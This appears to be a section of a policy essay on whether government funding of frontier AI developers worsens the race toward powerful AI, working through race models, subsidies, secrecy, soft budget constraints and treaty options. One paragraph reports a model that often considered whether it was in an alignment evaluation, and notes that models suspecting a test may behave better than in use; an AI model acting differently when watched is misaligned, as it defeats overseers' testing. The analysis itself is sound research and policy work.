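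Developers have weakened some safety promises even when money was plentiful. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety policy that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate protections in advance, according to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Investors put $30 billion into Anthropic that month. Both changes had more to do with competitors than with a shortage of funds.

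Private and public developers can both sacrifice safety work. The administration proposed cutting the Pentagon's testing office by two-thirds even though defence money was not short. Private and public developers differ in who finds out about such changes. Journalists could compare Anthropic's old and new policies because the company had published both.

### Buying finished models and paying for classified development

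Most of the American government's spending on frontier developers so far has gone toward using and adapting existing models. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, for example, was to integrate AI across the department. When a government buys a model that is also sold to the public, the developer still has to publish its safety report, and researchers and ordinary users still find faults. But the public doesn't see how officials use the model, which is a serious problem because the danger of surveillance and weapons lies in their use.

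Anthropic trained Claude Gov for national-security customers, so tests of the public Claude cannot fully show how the government version behaves. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested Claude Gov with prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. Such testing is becoming less reliable everywhere, because a model that suspects a test may behave better during it than in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Military testers would therefore benefit from comparing their results with those of outside researchers.

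If a government paid to develop a new frontier model inside a classified facility, nearly all of these checks would disappear. There would be no public release to trigger California's reporting duty, no European sale and no ordinary users. NSPM-11 allows for this, since it lets agencies develop AI internally and calls for a plan for highly secure computing facilities. Congress would first have to provide the money.

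A developer in financial trouble would have the strongest reason to accept classified work and the least power to insist on outside evaluators. Evaluators could still take part if the government gave them security clearances, as it did for the inspectors of the nuclear weapons plants. But the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for classified work, so an evaluator that applied when a project began might not be cleared until after the first model was in use.

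## Whether state money strengthens the incentive to race

Governments usually mind losing to a foreign rival more than companies mind losing to a competitor, so a developer that works for a government may be under more pressure to hurry. But there are fewer governments than companies near the frontier, and a race with fewer participants is usually safer. Both effects appear in formal models of technology races, and in the simplest model they can cancel exactly. Most of these models take each racer's budget as given, so judging the effect of money also requires other arguments.

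### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m (μ in the paper). Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

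A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter m is how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. When m is small, a weak team can overtake almost any rival by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when developers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then face the same choice and pick the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, three things follow:

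- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ m.
- Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth s × (1 − e), so the extra chance of winning is worth s × e per unit.
- In the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

0.01 × s × e ÷ m = 0.01 ÷ n, so s = m ÷ (n × e).

If the formula gives more than 1, s is 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

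With m = 1, four firms with e = 0.5 choose

s = 1 ÷ (4 × 0.5) = 0.5.

Two state champions that hate losing twice as much, with e = 1, choose

s = 1 ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.5.

The risk of disaster is 50 percent in both cases, because halving the number of racers exactly offsets doubling the enmity. Other numbers give very different results:

| Racers | n | e | m | Safety chosen | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
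| Four firms | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| Two state champions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| Two less hostile state champions | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 | 33 percent |
| Three state champions | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 67 percent |
| Four firms that adopt their governments' enmity | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 75 percent |
| Four firms that mind losing very little | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two state champions, with capability counting for more | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 25 percent |

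The worst case in the table is a government that pays for all the existing firms and passes its fear of foreign rivals on to them. Merging them into one national project would at least reduce the number of racers. The comparison also depends heavily on the firms' earlier enmity, e, which is how much they minded losing. If e was already above 0.5, two state champions cannot be more dangerous than four firms, because e cannot exceed 1. If e was close to 0, a state takeover could turn a safe contest into a very risky one.

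Nobody has measured enmity (e) for a company or a government, but a high value for governments is at least plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. State programmes may also be a result of existing enmity rather than a cause of it. In the 1980s, for example, fear of Japan helped bring in American public money.

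In the model, teams cannot stop, wait, make a deal or respond to what a rival does. Only the winner's precautions matter, although in reality a losing developer could also cause a disaster. The race has a single finish line. The percentages depend on an arbitrary value of m, so they are not useful as forecasts. The model also has no budgets, so state money can enter it only indirectly, by changing how many teams there are, how much they mind losing or how far apart they are.

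### Subsidies and safety

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. Safety can become harder to achieve as performance rises, and the parameter θ (theta) measures how much harder. If θ is 2, a system that performs 1 percent better is 2 percent less safe unless its developer spends more on safety.

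Suppose that compute spent on safety and compute spent on performance each have square-root returns, so that four times the compute doubles the result. Suppose also that a developer with a 75 percent chance of avoiding disaster doubles its spending on both. If θ is 2, its chance falls to about 68 percent, because the added performance increases the risk more than the added safety reduces it. If θ is 0.5, its chance rises to about 78 percent. Under these assumptions, cheaper compute makes a race between equals more dangerous when θ is above 1 and safer when it is below 1. Jensen and colleagues do not know whether θ is above or below 1 for real AI systems.

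They also find that a modest subsidy for one developer can reduce safety, since it may bring a laggard level with the leader and give both a reason to cut corners. A very large subsidy makes a disaster almost impossible, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on precautions. When better performance makes safety much harder, subsidising the more productive developer is usually wiser than subsidising the weaker one.

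These results are a reason not to spread public money thinly among national champions, at least if the money would make them competitive. If South Korea's national teams succeeded, more developers would be racing close together at the frontier. More likely, they would produce an AI model well behind the frontier, which would hardly affect the race. The large subsidy is also less reassuring in practice than in the model of the race, where developers cannot enter or leave. If one American company received overwhelming support, a foreign government would probably respond with money of its own.

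### What secrecy does to a race

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled what happens when teams know more about their capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful but a weak one has to take risks, so a disaster is likely only when every team is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the danger arises when the top teams are closely matched.

For example, if the gap between the two best teams is 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it the same payoff (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to cut further. If the gap were 0.1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.2.

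Their formulas give these risks of disaster for the firms and state champions of the earlier example:

| Racers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms, m = 1 | 50 percent | 68 percent | 61 percent |
| Two state champions, m = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Four firms, m = 2 | 0 | 36 percent | 39 percent |
| Two state champions, m = 2 | 0 | 33 percent | 42 percent |

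The race is always safest here when teams don't know even their own progress, but no government could use this as a policy. A secret state project still knows its own progress, so it belongs in the middle column. For two hostile champions, secrecy makes no difference to the risk when m is 1 and lowers it when m is 2. This version of the race does not support the fear that publicly funded AI would be more dangerous because it was more secret.

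A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), partly reverses the finding. Its model drops the assumption that the highest score always wins and adds a measure of how decisive a lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 73 percent when it is 10. When luck matters a lot, public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge, because cutting corners gains little and a state that learns it is far behind may give up. When small leads settle the outcome, public knowledge gives close rivals an incentive to race dangerously. In one of the paper's examples, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge at a decisiveness of about 6.

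They illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". American planners could not check the claim, feared that they were behind, and quickly built more missiles. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with 40 in the United States. South Africa, however, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them to illustrate it, and South Africa's neighbours could hardly have raced even if they had known.

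Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as it nears its end. American, German and Soviet physicists published important results on nuclear fission when nobody knew whether a bomb was feasible, but the Americans began to hide theirs once a bomb looked achievable. By this reasoning, openness helps most early in a technology's development. It is less clear how decisive the AI race was by late 2026, since models were improving quickly but several developers remained close together.

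*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can see each other's progress and can wait until they understand a technology better before deploying it. If the two are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it may deploy an unsafe version because it has little other hope of winning. Catching up then reduces the shared risk. If it is far behind, or the two are only moderately hostile, it waits, and catching up increases the risk. The result for very hostile states is the opposite of what Jensen and colleagues found for developers that choose only once, where closeness is the main danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support for the idea that being behind encourages risk-taking, since participants who lagged chose the unsafe option more often, although they were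 playing a game and did not have to answer to a treasury or an army.

China probably comes closest to the capable laggard, while most national programmes in Europe and Asia are too far behind for a gamble to make sense. American export controls on chips could therefore reduce the danger if they left China that far behind too, or increase it if they left China just close enough to gamble.

The strongest argument against secrecy is that it undermines cooperation. Armstrong's model leaves this out because its teams never get the chance to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can slow down, speed up and react to each other over time. If the danger is high enough, each firm holds back without any agreement, because a disaster would end its own profits too. When new capabilities stay hidden, a firm can build a longer lead before its rival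 notices, so holding back becomes harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A classified programme would keep capabilities hidden for longer than a company that wants to sell its models would.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a large state project could stay secret, because outsiders can observe its data centres, electricity use, supply chains and staff. They also think the project would be dangerous whether or not spies could steal its results. If they could, the rival would keep pace and the project would lose its purpose. If they couldn't, the rival might attack the project before it was finished. They assume that the first state to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would gain a decisive military advantage, so their argument applies much less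 to a government that pays for ordinary improvements in existing models.

### The soft budget constraint

Race models predict how carefully a developer will work if it stays in the contest, but they are little help in predicting whether it will stay. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the soft budget constraint around 1980 to explain the behaviour of state-owned factories in socialist economies. A factory that lost money rarely closed, because the ministry covered the loss with a subsidy, tax relief, easy credit or permission to charge more. Managers came to expect this and started more projects than they could pay for. Kornai thought their constant demand for materials helped cause these economies' well-known shortages.

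The expectation of a rescue can matter before any rescue happens. Suppose that a new model costs $10 billion to train and has an even chance of earning $16 billion or nothing. A private investor expects to lose money:

(0.5 × $16 billion) − $10 billion = −$2 billion.

Now suppose the developer expects the government to cover $6 billion of its loss if the model fails. It would make $6 billion if the model succeeded and lose $4 billion if it didn't:

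(0.5 × $6 billion) − (0.5 × $4 billion) = $1 billion.

The developer goes ahead with a project that a firm on its own would have dropped, and taxpayers face an expected bill of $3 billion. A government might instead judge that staying level with a rival is worth $3 billion and pay for it openly. That spending would have a set price and an end date. Japan's Fifth Generation project, for example, ended on schedule. Under a soft budget constraint, however, nobody decides in advance how much the country is willing to lose.

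Public money doesn't always have this effect. American rocket makers came close to having a soft budget constraint because the Pentagon could not do without them. But Chinese guidance funds can pursue a founder personally for repayment, and Thinking Machines went bankrupt after DARPA's support weakened. The constraint is likely to be softest for a developer that a government regards as irreplaceable, which is also the developer most likely to be near the frontier.

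A rescue keeps a competitor in the race. If three champions with e = 1 and m = 1 are racing and one fails, the risk in Armstrong's model falls from 67 to 50 percent. A government that saves the third champion gives up that reduction. But a developer with a secure budget has less need to rush out a product before its cash runs out. Fudenberg and Koh find that players who care more about the distant future are more likely to hold back. A patient state owner could therefore slow the race if it didn't make next year's money depend on beating a rival this year. Politicians often find that condition hard to meet, and South Korea's elimination contest is designed to make funding depend on beating rivals.

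### Scarce capital as a brake

MacCarthy and Klaus argue that the developers are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would gain if both stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic each buy enormous amounts of compute for training because they fear that the other will gain a permanent lead. If new data centres are built more slowly, training becomes more expensive and a rival is less likely to produce a model good enough to take their customers. Each company can then safely spend less on training and more on running its existing models, which bring in the revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus point out that spending on Fable 5, which they describe as Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has levelled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools.

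The claim that new models bring ever smaller improvements is weak, because METR found in its November report on Anthropic that progress was speeding up. A company that expects this to continue has a strong reason to keep training even when compute is expensive. The claim that a business may not pay for a better model if a cheaper one meets its needs is more convincing.

Scarcity also has to affect every developer in the race. If American investors withdrew while Chinese state funds kept paying, only the American side would slow down. But China's frontier developers are also short of money, so a worldwide loss of confidence could slow both countries. The effect on safety then depends on θ, which measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. A developer with less compute cuts performance more than precautions only if θ is high. Otherwise, a shortage of compute may reduce safety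 more than performance.

A slump would slow private developers that depend on outside investors more than a well-funded government. It could even help a state-backed developer, whose money would buy more chips and engineers than in the boom. Public money would also weaken the slump's restraint on racing by giving private rivals a new reason to fear falling behind.

### From the frontier to wide use

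Governments might respond to a crash by spending on cheaper models and on getting people to use them, which would fit the shift away from the frontier that Bego expects. Military demand already points partly that way. She reports that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Many planners had concluded from Ukraine's cheap drones that a country's commercial technology matters as much as its traditional arms industry.

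In Armstrong's terms, wide use of AI probably lowers e. A country that uses AI well in its hospitals and factories loses little when its neighbour does the same, whereas only one country can be the first to build a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that if the benefits of AI spread gradually through economies, other states can keep up, and leading the development gives no decisive military advantage.

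Open models could weaken the contest further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that divide their compute between customers, research and safety. In the model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, developers release models late and keep some research to themselves, and a published model also helps foreign rivals. A state that wants wide use at home may still not want it abroad. For example, the Chinese government's proposed export controls could reduce such releases.

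Wide use of AI has its own dangers, which the race models mostly leave out. An army that quickly adopts thousands of cheap systems may deploy some before testing them properly. Wide use is also harder to limit by treaty, since Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could hardly tell military from civilian uses of general AI. Idle data centres in China show that officials can also pay for capacity long before anyone wants to use it.

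### Agreement among a few governments

When every laboratory is racing, one laboratory's restraint achieves little. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule would extend this to 69 months. The assumed risk of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and about 4 percent under the rule. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. The size of the gap between the race and the rule is uncertain because the inputs are assumptions. The gap arises because each laboratory keeps the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.

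On 29 September 2026, five leading American AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each company still has an incentive to hurry. No Chinese company signed it.

Two governments could in principle do better, because each can bind all the developers in its own country and then has only one foreign party to watch. Katzke and Futerman call the choice between them a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

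10 × p > (2 × p) + (1 − p), so p > 1/9, or about 11 percent.

A government would need very little trust in its rival. But if racing alone were worth 9, it would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and the government would race whatever it believed. So the argument depends mainly on how dangerous officials think winning would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the model, both states find a pause worthwhile once they consider a catastrophe much worse than losing, and the temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level.

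Limits that a state can enforce on its own companies are harder to apply to the state itself, because nobody can force a state to comply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) regards START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear forces, as perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty had detailed methods of checking compliance. Russia later suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START, and accused the United States of breaking it.

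Checking compliance is also a security risk, because inspectors may learn a rival's other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, since the largest training centres are easy to see and states could keep military computing elsewhere. Underground sites like those Emirati officials are considering would presumably make the problem harder to manage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a limit between two countries lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that cheaper monitoring extends that time. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that, as a first step, major powers tell each other where their main data centres are and how capable their internal models have become.

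The leader could also offer the laggard a deal like the one in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Stafford and Trager, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can hold without outside enforcement, but not when the two are nearly level. State funding helps secure a deal only if it gives a government more control over its developers. A government can already regulate private developers without funding them, and the rivalry that led it to invest may make officials less willing to bargain.

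### Observations that would favour each view

A rise in public spending would fit several of these views, so the purpose and terms of the money matter more than its size.

| View | Observations that would favour it | Observations that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| State money strengthens the race | A government pays for a frontier training run that investors refused, and shortens safety tests because a rival is close | State-backed developers take as long over testing as private ones, or longer |
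| Soft budgets keep racers going | Officials cover repeated losses at the same developer without setting a limit | Governments let a frontier developer fail or merge |
| Scarcity slows the race | Developers in both countries train fewer large models while keeping up their safety work | Training continues at the same pace and safety teams shrink |
| States shift to wide use | New public money goes to small and open models, training for users and computing vouchers | Governments go on judging national models by how close they are to the best |
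| A few governments can agree on limits | The United States and China exchange data-centre locations and let inspectors check a limit | Each side hides its largest sites or rejects outside checks |

The safety observations are the hardest to make. Outsiders could compare published reports on commercial models from before and after a bust, but only evaluators with security clearances could make the same comparison for classified models.

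OpenAI's fundraising could provide an early case. If investors supplied less than the company's reduced target and a federal agency covered part of the shortfall, the contract would show whether the agency had asked for faster results, longer testing or neither.
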